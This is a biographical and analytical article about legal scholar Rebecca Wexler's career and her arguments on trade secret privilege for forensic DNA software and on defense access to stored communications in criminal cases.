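# Rebecca Wexler: career and legal scholarship, from public defense to Berkeley and Columbia

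## Wexler's career from documentary film to Columbia Law School

Rebecca Wexler is an American scholar of evidence law, the rules that govern what a court may consider in deciding a case. She studies secrecy about technology, particularly what happens to people accused of crimes when the police, a software company or an internet platform withholds information relevant to the case. Columbia Law School lists her as its Alfred W. Bressler Professor of Law. She joined its faculty on July 1, 2025, after six years at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law. Before becoming a law professor, she made documentary films, spent a year defending criminal cases in New York and clerked for two federal judges.

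### Four terms and an example

Suppose police find a gun that several people have handled. A laboratory analyzes DNA from the grip with probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a mixed or degraded sample points to a particular person. The result points to the defendant, and the defense lawyer wants an expert to check the program's source code, the human-readable instructions that make it up.

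The lawyer begins with discovery, the process by which each side in a case obtains evidence from the other before trial. But prosecutors may have only the program's output, because the code belongs to the company that sells it. So the lawyer turns to a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony that can be sent to someone outside the case. The company can resist by claiming a trade secret privilege, an evidentiary privilege that lets the owner of commercially valuable secret information withhold relevant evidence from a court case. If the judge upholds the claim, the defense never sees the code, but the jury may still hear the DNA result.

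The judge can also issue a protective order, which lets a party see sensitive evidence but limits who may see it and how they may use it. Judges in civil lawsuits commonly protect trade secrets this way. In *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* (2024), Wexler told a Senate hearing that a lawyer who broke such an order could face professional discipline, a criminal contempt charge and a lawsuit from the trade secret's owner.

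By her own account, Wexler spends more class time than other professors on the privileges that cover trade secrets, national security and police surveillance technology, which are less familiar than attorney-client and spousal privilege. In an interview for *Rebecca Wexler*, a Columbia Law School profile marking her appointment, she explained why privileges interest her. Most rules of evidence at least appear to be aimed at the truth, because courts admit some things and exclude others to reach accurate decisions. Privileges, she said, "keep things secret and make decisions less accurate." Society accepts the loss of accuracy because it values the secrets more, and she wants to know who makes that choice and who benefits from it.

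### Film, Sri Lanka and law school

Wexler came to law eight years after college. She studied the history of science and technology at Harvard College, graduating summa cum laude in 2005, and then went to Wolfson College, Cambridge, on a Gates Cambridge scholarship. She finished a master's degree there in 2006, which Gates Cambridge's *Rebecca Wexler* lists as history and philosophy of science and medicine. Her first scholarly article, "Onward, Christian Penguins," drew on both this training and her new work in film. Published in 2008 in a journal of the history and philosophy of biology, it is about wildlife films and the image of scientific authority.

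Wexler worked in documentary film for seven years. According to InfoconDB's *Rebecca Wexler*, a speaker biography from that period, she was an associate producer and researcher on documentaries for HBO, VH1 and the PBS history series *American Experience*, and she directed films for the Yale Art Gallery and the Long Wharf Theatre. She also shot a film in Guinea for a museum installation.

Wexler taught documentary filmmaking at Yale Law School before she was a student there. In 2010 and 2011, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Rebecca Wexler*, she co-founded and taught the Yale Visual Law Project, in which law students learned to make documentaries. Her students worked on films about stop and frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people on the street, and about the deportation of noncitizen military veterans. Wexler told Columbia Law School that she found this more meaningful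 than her own films and thought, "I want to do work like that."

She first went to Sri Lanka, where she spent part of 2012 as a Fulbright scholar working with filmmakers in the Tamil region after the country's civil war. Her interest was already shifting toward evidence. That September she lectured in Colombo on documentary film as legal advocacy and evidence, and in January 2013 she spoke at Yale about video evidence and the production of objectivity in postwar Sri Lanka. In 2014 she published two opinion pieces in Sri Lankan outlets about transparency in the United Nations investigation of war crimes in the country. One was titled "U.N. Investigators for Sri Lanka, Show Your Work," and a good deal of her later writing about American police makes a similar call for transparency.

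Evidence was the course that excited Wexler most in her first year at Yale Law School. "I've long been interested in truth, representation, and knowledge production," she said in the Columbia profile. She had followed philosophical debates about objectivity since studying the history of science, and she settled on evidence as the place where such questions arise in law. On the first day of the course, she told the professor that she wanted to teach the subject too.

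Her student writing was mostly about secrecy and digital technology, though little of it was yet about criminal trials. Her 2014 essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* was about warrant canaries, which are standing notices that a company has received no secret government demand for data. If the notice disappears, users can infer that the company has received one. In 2015 she published an article on copyright enforcement and fundamental rights. Her 2016 piece on the gag orders attached to national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records, proposed giving targets and the public more notice of such investigations. She interned at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in the summer of 2014 and served as an editor of the *Forum*.

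As a student at Yale, Wexler won the 2015 Nathan Burkan Prize for the best paper in copyright law. She also won the Miller Prize, for the best paper on the Bill of Rights, in both 2015 and 2016. She received her law degree in 2016.

### A fellowship year in public defense, 2016–17

Wexler spent the year between law school and a clerkship as a Yale Public Interest Fellow in the criminal defense practice of the Legal Aid Society, a New York organization that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. It was her only year as a public defender. During the fellowship, she was also lawyer-in-residence at Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation.

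The cases were unusual for a first-year lawyer. Data & Society's *Rebecca Wexler* names four kinds of computer-derived evidence in the prosecutions she helped to defend:

- Stingray surveillance, in which a device imitates a phone tower so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal themselves
- cell site location tracking, which places a phone by the towers it has used
- probabilistic DNA analysis software, as in the example of the gun
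- ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire

In each of these, evidence that might have come from a human witness comes from a machine or program, which a defense lawyer cannot cross-examine. To test the evidence, the lawyer has to find out how the tool works, and the people who know are usually the company that makes it and the police who use it.

Wexler also started a project to analyze the Legal Aid Society's internal data, which represented 230,000 criminal cases a year. She set up partnerships for the analysis with GovLab, a research group that applies data to public problems, and the Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice nonprofit. Figures on criminal cases usually come from prosecutors and police departments, and a defense-side collection of this size was rare. The project fitted her later interest in what the prosecution and the defense are each able to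 know.

Wexler has called her fellowship year deeply formative, and described her colleagues as protecting people "who had no other shield against potential wrongful convictions." She had begun to develop her main idea before then. In October 2015, while still a student, she published "Convicted by Code" in *Slate*, which made the case for letting defendants inspect the software that forensic laboratories use against them. Through the fellowship, she gained clients and examples from live cases for this argument.

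In December 2016, Wexler presented a paper, "Deadly Secrets," at Data & Society. In February 2017 she testified on trade secrets in criminal cases at a New York State Assembly hearing, and in March she took a draft on trade secrets as an evidentiary privilege to conferences at Santa Clara and Yale. She published "When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail" in *The New York Times* that June and a longer article in the *Washington Monthly* the same summer. The scholarly version of her argument, "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets," came out in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2018 and became her best-known article.

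She continued to work with public defenders after leaving the job. In 2021 she lectured at a national forensics training session run by the Legal Aid Society, and gave similar lectures to public defenders in New Jersey and to the federal defender's office in Manhattan. She has also advised PDQuery, a nonprofit that offers technical consultations to public defenders.

### Two clerkships and the academic job market

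Wexler clerked for two federal judges, a job that involves researching the law and helping to draft opinions. She worked for Judge Pierre N. Leval of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2017–18 and Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal trial court in Manhattan in 2018–19. She said in the Columbia profile that future law professors more often choose appellate courts, but that someone who plans to teach evidence should spend time in a trial court. She remembered eating three meals a day at her desk for a year.

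Wexler was looking for a teaching post during the first of these clerkships. According to her summer 2025 curriculum vitae, she presented the trade secrets article to eleven law faculties between October 2017 and February 2018, including Harvard, Yale and Chicago. She presented it at Columbia on January 25, 2018, and at Berkeley, the last of the eleven, three weeks later. She joined the Berkeley faculty in 2019.

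### Berkeley, 2019–2025

Wexler started at Berkeley as an assistant professor and taught Evidence throughout her time there. In her first semester, she added a course called "Secrecy: The Use and Abuse of Information Control in the Courts." She became a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology in 2019 and of the Berkeley Center for Criminal Law & Justice in 2023. Her curriculum vitae, prepared shortly before she left, lists no end date for either post, but according to Columbia's profile she held both while at Berkeley.

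"Privacy as Privilege," one of two articles Wexler published in 2021, appeared in the *Harvard Law Review*. It had won the Reidenberg-Kerr Award of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in 2020, before publication. According to PLSC's *Honors & Awards*, the prize commemorates the scholars Joel R. Reidenberg and Ian Kerr and honors excellent work by junior scholars; in Wexler's year it went to papers by faculty members without tenure, judged on overall merit. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers named the article a "must read" in 2021. Privacy scholars tend to favor limits on access to personal data, while defense lawyers often need that data for their clients, so the article was honored by groups with different concerns.

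Wexler received a third distinction for a paper she wrote with four co-authors, including the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Ran Canetti. In 2022, "Verification Dilemmas, Law, and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs" received an honorable mention from the Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award as one of the year's top eight privacy papers. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The method appeals to a scholar of privilege because it might let a court verify a claim about secret software while the software stayed secret.

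Some of her work in these years was outside criminal defense. She wrote with Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, about digital privacy and abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. She and six co-authors also wrote a guide to managing trade secret cases, which the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, issued for judges in 2023.

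Wexler was a co-principal investigator on two grants. The Algorand Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, gave $1 million for a center on decentralization technologies in 2022–23. A National Science Foundation program that trains graduate students gave $3 million for "Computational Research for Equity in the Legal System," which was to run from 2023 to 2028.

Wexler's curriculum vitae lists the training grant as "Cancelled in 2025," when federal agencies terminated many research grants. University of California researchers sued, and in June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered the National Science Foundation and two other agencies to restore grants they had cancelled, Newsday reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* defined a class of University of California researchers who led projects under terminated grants. It is unclear whether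 the order restored this grant.

### The White House science office, 2023

From January to June 2023, Wexler took leave from Berkeley to work in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where her title was senior policy advisor for science and justice. She helped carry out President Joe Biden's executive order on "effective, accountable policing and criminal justice practices."

Wexler contributed to reports on discovery, face recognition, and body-worn cameras and recordings. She described the job as a chance to put ideas from her scholarship into practice, especially on defendants' access to information about surveillance and forensic technologies. President Donald Trump revoked the order that the reports were meant to serve on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Wexler has pointed out that the reports remain publicly available.

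### From visitor to professor at Columbia

Wexler was the James S. Carpentier Visiting Professor of Law at Columbia in fall 2023, then returned to Berkeley. On January 24, 2024, she testified before a Senate subcommittee about AI in criminal investigations. Her statement and the witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions* (2024) both give her rank as assistant professor. Her curriculum vitae dates her Hoessel-Armstrong chair at Berkeley to 2024–2025, so she probably took it up later in 2024 and held it for little more than a year.

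Wexler moved permanently to Columbia in the summer of 2025. Leiter Reports' *Lateral hires in law with tenure or on tenure-track, 2024-25* (2025), an annual record of professors changing law schools, lists her move from Berkeley under evidence, law and technology, and criminal law. Columbia announced that she would teach Evidence and a seminar on law and technology. Wexler said her reasons for moving included the criminal law scholar Daniel Richman and David Pozen, whose work on government transparency she has long admired.

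Some online biographies of Wexler are out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rebecca Wexler* still lists her as an assistant professor at Berkeley, and Lawfare's *Rebecca Wexler* still lists her as holding her former chair there. Columbia Law School's *Fall 2026 Faculty Directory* (2026) lists her among the full-time professors.

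## Secret software in criminal trials

Wexler's best-known proposal is that courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She drafted *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) during her year at the Legal Aid Society and has since repeated its argument to Congress and in a 2026 book chapter. The California prosecution of Martell Chubbs is a good test of the proposal because the appeal judges explained in detail why they refused him the software's source code.

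### The Chubbs case

The California Court of Appeal described the facts in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). In 1977 someone murdered a 17-year-old in her apartment in Long Beach. A private laboratory, Sorenson Forensics, tested swabs from the body in 2011 and found DNA from three people. The next year it matched the main male profile to Chubbs and estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans had that profile. Prosecutors charged him with murder. They then sent a slide to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that makes a probabilistic genotyping program called TrueAllele. Its owner, Mark Perlin, calculated that the match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times as probable as a chance match with an unrelated Black person.

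TrueAllele works in two steps. A DNA profile records which pair of genetic variants a person has at each of a set of locations. In a mixture, several people's variants overlap, so the program first works out which pairs each contributor might have had and gives each possibility a probability. It then compares those possibilities with the suspect's profile and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if Chubbs contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did

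To do this, the program needs assumptions, such as the number of contributors, which Cybergenetics took to be two or three. Sorenson's figure was instead a random match probability, which is how often a profile occurs in a population. For a clear profile from one person, the likelihood ratio is roughly the inverse of the random match probability, so a probability of one in 10,000 corresponds to a ratio of about 10,000. Chubbs's lawyer therefore had two figures from the same evidence that differed by a factor of about 160 trillion.

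She asked for the source code to cross-examine Perlin about the difference. She argued that the DNA was the only evidence against her client. Prosecutors replied that disclosure would be "financially devastating" to Cybergenetics. The company offered to run a limited set of the defense's data and explain the system to defense experts, but it would not give them a working copy, which cost $60,000.

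The trial judge ordered disclosure under a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, the prosecution refused to hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

In January 2015 the appeal court reversed the disclosure order. It borrowed a test from civil cases, under which a party seeking a trade secret must first make a "particularized showing" that the secret is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The defense already had manuals, patent documents and published articles. The court also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not extend to obtaining privileged material before trial.

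This test is hard to meet because the defense has to explain what the code might reveal before anyone on its side has read it.

Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, according to Cybergenetics (2022). Wexler has described TrueAllele as software "used to convict him," but no jury heard its result. Cybergenetics also published likelihood ratios that other programs calculated from the same data, which were about 5 billion for LRmix, 1.6 trillion for Lab Retriever and 25 quadrillion for STRmix. All of them point strongly to Chubbs, so a code review might not have helped him. But TrueAllele's figure is about 300 million times LRmix's, so the result depends heavily on a program's design. In a case with weaker DNA evidence, a difference that large could decide the verdict.

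### What the code revealed in New York

Defense experts in New York soon had an example of how reading source code could bear on reliability, which the California judges had been unable to see. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner had written its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and for years claimed a trade secret privilege over the code. A federal judge ordered access in 2016. As Wexler told the Senate, a defense expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data from certain calculations without alerting the user. The office had added the function after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, without telling the commission.

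According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the flaw tended to make FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The judge later lifted the protective order, and the news organization ProPublica published the code. The city replaced FST with STRmix.

The discovery about FST shows what a code review could find, which was the California court's question. Tests that the office ran before the change could not have caught the problem, because the program that analyzed people's DNA afterward was no longer the one the commission had approved. FST is one program, and the discovery does not establish how many defendants the problem affected.

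### How old is the privilege?

Wexler begins her case against the privilege with its history. Her archival research suggested that the privilege is newer than its wide acceptance implies. Judges tend to treat it as a settled part of evidence law, and she counted at least 21 states that had written some form of it into their rules. As the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson summarized the research in a 2017 review for Jotwell, courts at first recognized no such privilege, and when they began to shield commercial secrets, they did so to keep witnesses from incriminating themselves. In the early twentieth century, Judge Learned Hand opposed a privilege in civil cases, while John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, supported one. A model code adopted Wigmore's view, but only for civil cases.

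California was the first state to adopt a version for criminal cases, in 1991, and its purpose was to keep secrets from the public during a trial. According to Wexler, the Chubbs ruling was the first in which an appeal court used it to keep evidence from a defendant.

Chubbs's lawyer similarly argued that the California statute allowed only a protective order or a closed courtroom in criminal cases. The California Court of Appeal answered that it made no sense to force an owner to disclose a secret that the defense had not shown it needed.

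The history is useful to Wexler mainly because it shifts the burden of argument. If the criminal privilege is a recent extension of a civil rule, judges who apply it are making a choice and should have to defend it, though the history cannot show that the choice is wrong. The court's answer also points to a limit on her proposal. California already requires specific facts to justify an ordinary subpoena, and Wexler relies on such limits to prevent fishing expeditions. A judge who found the Chubbs declarations too vague to overcome the privilege might also have found them too vague for a subpoena.

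### Harm to defendants, and the case for validation studies

In her 2017 article for *The New York Times*, Wexler wrote about Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court had sentenced to life without parole for a series of sexual assaults and burglaries. Johnson said he was innocent. According to Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018), the main evidence was DNA that TrueAllele had linked to him, and Perlin refused to show the code to Johnson's expert even though Johnson's lawyer offered to sign a protective order. A capital defendant in Pennsylvania also went to trial without access to TrueAllele's code, though the jury acquitted him.

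The problem extends beyond DNA software. Wexler describes a New York prisoner who was denied parole because of a flawed risk score. He found an error in the data behind the score but could not prove that the error mattered, because the developer kept the weights of the factors secret. She adds that a trade secret privilege invites vendors to claim it too broadly, and that it suggests to the public that the government values intellectual property above a defendant's liberty.

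Most courts have replied that validation studies are enough. In these studies, scientists test a program on samples whose contributors they already know. In the leading example, *People v Wakefield* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the admission of TrueAllele evidence. John Wakefield had challenged it under New York's test for new science, which requires that specialists generally accept a technique. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2022), the judges also held that the defense was not entitled to the code, either for the admissibility hearing or to confront the witnesses at trial. A concurring opinion suggested that a court could order access under a protective order in a future case.

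Perlin has also made the argument on practical grounds. He told the California court that reading through TrueAllele's code, about 170,000 lines, would yield nothing meaningful. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* asked why anyone would spend ten years reading code when they could test the software on data.

In reply, Wexler pointed the Senate to a Government Accountability Office finding that developers or law enforcement agencies had carried out most studies of probabilistic genotyping software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, found that most published validation studies lacked enough public data for an independent assessment.

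Her reply succeeds against any court that treats a vendor's own studies as independent review, but it does not show that validation is worthless. Well-designed tests are probably better than reading code for finding out how often a program is wrong. Code review is useful for other things, such as checking whether the program does what its documentation describes and whether anyone has changed it since the tests. Even widely used programs have errors of this sort. The makers of STRmix have acknowledged bugs that affected 60 cases in Australia. A defendant facing a long sentence has good reason to want both testing and code review.

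### Would protective orders be enough?

Vendors mainly fear that competitors will copy their software. Perlin told the California court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and that a competitor with the code could easily reproduce it. Wexler answers that a protective order deals with this risk, as it does in civil lawsuits.

The best support for her position comes from patent cases, where a company suing over a patent can obtain source code more easily than a person facing prison can. Michaels (2023), in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, describes how judges in patent cases regularly order a company to show its code to the other side, which may be a direct competitor. A common arrangement is to put the code on a standalone computer and let the owner watch the inspection.

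In the conclusion of her article, which Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, Wexler reports that Cybergenetics began voluntarily offering defense experts limited access under protective orders after she posted a draft in February 2017. She took this as evidence that such orders are sufficient. The timing does not prove that her draft caused the change.

Much of the later dispute has been about the terms of access. In a New Jersey case, according to Criminal Legal News, Cybergenetics at first wanted the defense expert to read the code on a device at the prosecutor's office, taking notes but making no copies. In the California case *People v. Superior Court*, the defendant could have seen material on STRmix by signing a nondisclosure agreement, but his lawyer thought the agreement might prevent the defense from using the material. A vendor can therefore offer access of little practical use, and abolishing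 the privilege would leave judges to settle these details case by case.

FST is an awkward example for Wexler here because its code did become public, which is what vendors fear. But that happened after the judge chose to lift the order, not through a leak by a defense expert, and the code belonged to a city agency with no sales to lose.

### Trade secret law and the incentive to invent

Wexler's last main argument is that the privilege gives owners more protection than trade secret law does. Trade secret law targets misappropriation, which generally means obtaining a secret by improper means or breaking a duty to keep it. An expert who reads code under a court order does neither. She compares the privilege to "inevitable disclosure," a controversial doctrine that lets judges in some states block conduct, typically a former employee's new job, because it might lead to a leak. Written Description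 (2017), an intellectual property blog, explains her point that the privilege goes further, since courts uphold it without asking whether a leak is likely in the particular case.

Supporters of the privilege say companies would not invest in forensic software without secrecy. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted a form of this argument in 2012, reasoning that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. But showing code to one expert under a court order is very different from giving the program away.

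Wexler replies that defendants are unlikely to become business competitors and that more openness might improve forensic science. Ram adds that the government is the main buyer of these tools and could pay for innovation in other ways, such as grants and prizes. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, conclude that shielding these tools from court-ordered disclosure is unlikely to serve the goals of trade secret law.

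Events since 2017 support Wexler on this point. Cybergenetics has shown its code to some defense experts and is still in business. In its *Appellate Decisions* (2026), the company counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele evidence, across seventeen states and five federal districts. Because the company disclosed its code only to a few people under strict conditions, its experience does not show what would happen if vendors had to publish their code, which Wexler does not ask for.

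She returned to the subject in April 2026 with a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook on technology in courts. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Wexler 2026) keeps every main claim of the Stanford article, and the two abstracts are almost identical. The new abstract refers to AI tools instead of "machine learning and other computer systems," and drops the statement that her view contrasts sharply with the general view among courts, legislatures and scholars.

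### Two requests to Congress

In January 2024 Wexler asked a Senate subcommittee for two changes. The first was to require vendors to let researchers with no stake in the results audit AI tools used in criminal cases. She suggested that Congress could enforce this by giving police agencies federal grants only for systems that researchers are free to test. The second was to bar both the prosecution and the defense from using the trade secret privilege to block relevant evidence, and to have judges order disclosure under a reasonable protective order instead. Congress can do this because the Federal Rules of Evidence let it change privileges by statute.

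Her example for the first request came from Berkeley, where she and other researchers had tried to buy a research license for TrueAllele in 2021. The company replied that it "does not provide research licenses," though its representatives had told courts for years that the product was subject to peer review. The *Wakefield* opinion mentions a free trial that people can use to check the program on a known sample, but that is a poor substitute for a study that researchers design and run themselves.

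In "Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software" (2022), Wexler and five co-authors, including the computer scientists Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt, proposed robust adversarial testing. Validation studies usually report how a program performs across many samples. In adversarial testing, the defense instead looks for conditions close to those of its own case in which the program goes wrong. For a case like Chubbs's, this might mean testing old, degraded mixtures with two or three contributors while varying the assumptions. The tester can do much of this without reading the source code, but must be able to run the program many times, which is why a license matters.

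### Bills and rulings since 2018

Representative Mark Takano of California put Wexler's proposal into the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which he introduced in 2019, 2021, and February 2024. The bill would end the trade secret privilege in federal criminal cases and set standards for testing forensic software. None of the three versions passed, and the third lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Hill's *How AI risks creating a ‘black box’* reports that the legislation never gained enough support.

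Her article has had a mixed reception in court. Wexler (2025) lists a citation by a federal appeals court in *United States v. Clarke* (2020), though citing the article does not mean endorsing its whole argument. The clearest victory for her position came in Corey Pickett's case in New Jersey in February 2021. The appeal court held that an independent expert could examine TrueAllele's code before the hearing on admissibility, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The judges wrote that without such scrutiny, nobody could realistically find that the software "properly implements the underlying science," the Associated Press (2021) reported. Later that month, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered disclosure after Cybergenetics had said it was unwilling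 to hand over the code.

These cases are exceptions. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 cases from several states, the most recent a Georgia ruling from February 2026. Courts refused access to the code in 14 of them and granted it in two, Pickett's and one in Virginia. For the other eight, the company records only that a ruling on admissibility addressed the code. The list comes from an interested party and omits the Ellis case, but it is broadly consistent with other accounts.

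Defendants have had some success with challenges that do not depend on source code. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in Tyler Johnston's case. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* attributes the decision to gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and to a difficult sample involving six biological relatives.

The most important recent ruling on TrueAllele went against disclosure. In March 2026, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the program's use in a case about DNA on a gun. Anderson argued that he should have had the source code so that he could test the software independently, but the judges found the existing independent testing sufficient, according to the National Law Review. His lawyers had weakened their position by conceding that scientists had tested the program and published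 peer-reviewed studies of it. Wexler urges courts to examine both points more closely.

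## Defense access to internet records and police methods

Even when no software company claims a trade secret, two other rules can keep evidence from the defense. A federal privacy statute stops internet companies from handing over their users' messages, and a privilege that judges developed lets the police keep their investigative methods secret. Wexler wants courts to stop using the statute to block defense subpoenas. She would keep the police privilege but make it much harder to claim.

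### Privacy laws that favor the police

Police in New York jailed a man, known as John Doe, for allegedly violating a family court order. The woman who accused him had given police screenshots of harassing texts and a threatening, whispered voicemail, and neither the police nor the prosecutor questioned the evidence. Doe's lawyer, Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society, subpoenaed SpoofCard, a company whose customers can make calls and texts appear to come from someone else's number. Its records showed that the accuser had sent the messages to herself and used a voice changer for the voicemail. The prosecutor dropped the charges.

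Wexler (2021) opens *Privacy Asymmetries* with this case because the subpoena worked. If a privacy statute had barred it, Doe might have stayed in jail, even though the police could have obtained the same records at any time. She calls a statute a privacy asymmetry when it lets the police, but not defense investigators, obtain data. Such statutes typically contain an exception for law enforcement and do not mention the defense, and courts have repeatedly treated that omission as a ban.

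The imbalance matters because in American criminal cases, only the defense has the job of looking for evidence in the defendant's favor. Prosecutors must hand over important evidence of this kind if they have it, but neither they nor the police have a general duty to look for it. Wexler concludes that these statutes selectively suppress evidence of innocence. That is a little too strong, since police investigations also turn up evidence that clears people, but in Doe's case only his lawyer had a reason to contact SpoofCard.

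Wexler thinks most of these gaps are accidents. They appear in laws on communications, health, education and finance without any clear pattern, and she found at least eight federal privacy bills from the previous two years that would have added more. She proposes adding a standard clause to the end of every privacy statute so that nothing in the statute would prohibit compliance with "otherwise valid warrants, subpoenas, or court orders." Legislators could still choose to favor the police, but they would have to write that into the statute and explain why.

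### How the Stored Communications Act blocks defense subpoenas

The most important example is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986. It forbids companies that provide messaging, email and similar services to the public from knowingly revealing the contents of stored messages to "any person or entity." The Act lists nine exceptions. For instance, a company may deliver a message to its recipient or release it with the consent of the sender or recipient. Another exception lets government agencies compel disclosure, usually with a search warrant, which a defendant cannot get. None of the exceptions mentions a defense subpoena for messages, although the defense can obtain less private records, such as an account holder's name and phone number.

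Courts have given defendants some access. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that Facebook could not use the Act to resist a subpoena for posts that a user had made public and left public. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020) restated that holding in *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the case of a man accused of trying to murder Jeffrey Renteria. The defendant wanted all of Renteria's Facebook communications, including restricted posts and private messages, which are much harder to get.

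### The argument of "Privacy as Privilege"

When Wexler (2021), in *Privacy as Privilege*, took up the question, every appeal court to have ruled on it had sided with the technology companies. She argued that all of them were wrong. Her prize-winning article reaches that conclusion in four steps:

1. If the Act lets Facebook refuse an otherwise valid subpoena for relevant messages, then it creates an evidentiary privilege, whether or not judges call it one.
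2. The Supreme Court disfavors privileges. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), it told courts not to create them lightly or read them broadly, because they obstruct the search for truth.
3. A judge therefore should not infer a privilege from a statute that is silent or ambiguous on the point. When Congress wants one, it can use words such as "immune from legal process" or "shall not be subject to discovery."
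4. The Act contains no such words, so the ordinary subpoena rules apply, and a judge can weigh the user's privacy in each case.

The first step is the most original, because earlier courts had treated the question as one of privacy law and asked only whether the Act listed an exception for defendants. Wexler (2023) later explained in the essay *Ignorance of the Rules of Omission* that the label matters because someone who claims a privilege without calling it one avoids the limits courts have placed on privileges.

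Wexler accepts that a statute can occasionally create a privilege by implication, for example by broadly banning disclosure with few or no exceptions. The Stored Communications Act has nine exceptions, so it does not fit that description well.

### Joseph Colone and the code on GitHub

Wexler tested the argument as one of the pro bono lawyers for Joseph Colone, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death in 2017 for murder. A prosecution expert had testified that a victim's blood was in Colone's car and that a glove found near the crime scene carried a mixture of his DNA and the victim's. The prosecution relied on STRmix, the probabilistic genotyping program that New York later adopted, because examiners could not reach a conclusion with traditional techniques. According to Gizmodo, Colone wanted code stored on GitHub, a service where programmers keep and share software, hoping it would reveal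 flaws in the analysis.

GitHub refused, and the dispute went to the California courts. In October 2020, the California Court of Appeal rejected his request in a one-paragraph order, *Colone v. Superior Court*. The judges cited the Act's ban on disclosure, a 2006 civil case about stored emails, and a 2019 District of Columbia ruling that collected the decisions against criminal defendants. They did not discuss whether their reading created a privilege.

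In April 2021, Colone's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Colone v. Superior Court of California, San Francisco County* (2021), they wanted the Court to decide whether a federal statute must contain express privilege language before a court may find a privilege in it. They claimed that the federal appeals courts had split three to three on that question. Scholars, scientists and public defenders filed briefs in support. GitHub at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response in June, which suggests that at least one justice was interested.

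The Court declined to hear the case on October 4, 2021, leaving the California ruling in place, so Colone did not get the code. The Court did not decide whether Wexler's argument was right, and defense lawyers could still raise it elsewhere.

### Didwania's response

Vikas Didwania, a federal prosecutor in Chicago who also lectures at the University of Chicago Law School, published a detailed reply in a personal capacity, *A Response to Professor Rebecca Wexler's "Privacy as Privilege"* (2023). Didwania denies that the Act is silent or ambiguous, arguing that "any person" includes a defendant and that Congress would not have needed its exception for government warrants if the ban did not cover legal demands. Some other statutes contain a general exception for legal process, so Congress knew how to write one. In Didwania's view, a presumption against privileges helps a judge choose between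 two plausible readings, but the Act has only one.

Wexler instead uses the presumption to determine what Congress must write before judges may withhold evidence. In her view, a broad ban on disclosure is not enough by itself. The Supreme Court has given each side some support. In *St. Regis Paper Company v. United States* (1961), it upheld a federal agency's demand for a company's own copies of confidential census reports, because it would not suppress evidence unless a statute, strictly construed, required that. But in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), it held that the census law shielded the Census Bureau's address lists from discovery, even though the law's words "immune from legal process" covered only the copies that businesses kept.

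Didwania has the better reading if a judge starts with the text alone. Wexler's reading is persuasive only if the judge first agrees that the Act would create a privilege and that privileges need a clear statement. Didwania assumes the first point for the sake of argument, so the two disagree mainly about the second.

He also warns about privacy. An online account can hold years of messages with hundreds of people, and in one case a search of a Google account produced more than 430,000 documents. Unlike a warrant, a subpoena does not require probable cause. The Act penalizes government officials who improperly pass on what they obtain, but has no matching penalty for defendants or their lawyers.

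Wexler had already set out much of her answer in the *UCLA Law Review* article. In federal court, a defendant seeking documents before trial must identify them specifically and show a good-faith likelihood that they are relevant and admissible. The judge can reject a subpoena if it intrudes too far on privacy or if the defense could get the information less intrusively. Those rules should prevent most demands for a whole account, if judges enforce them. They can also block some legitimate requests, since a lawyer may not be able to describe messages that only the company and its users have seen.

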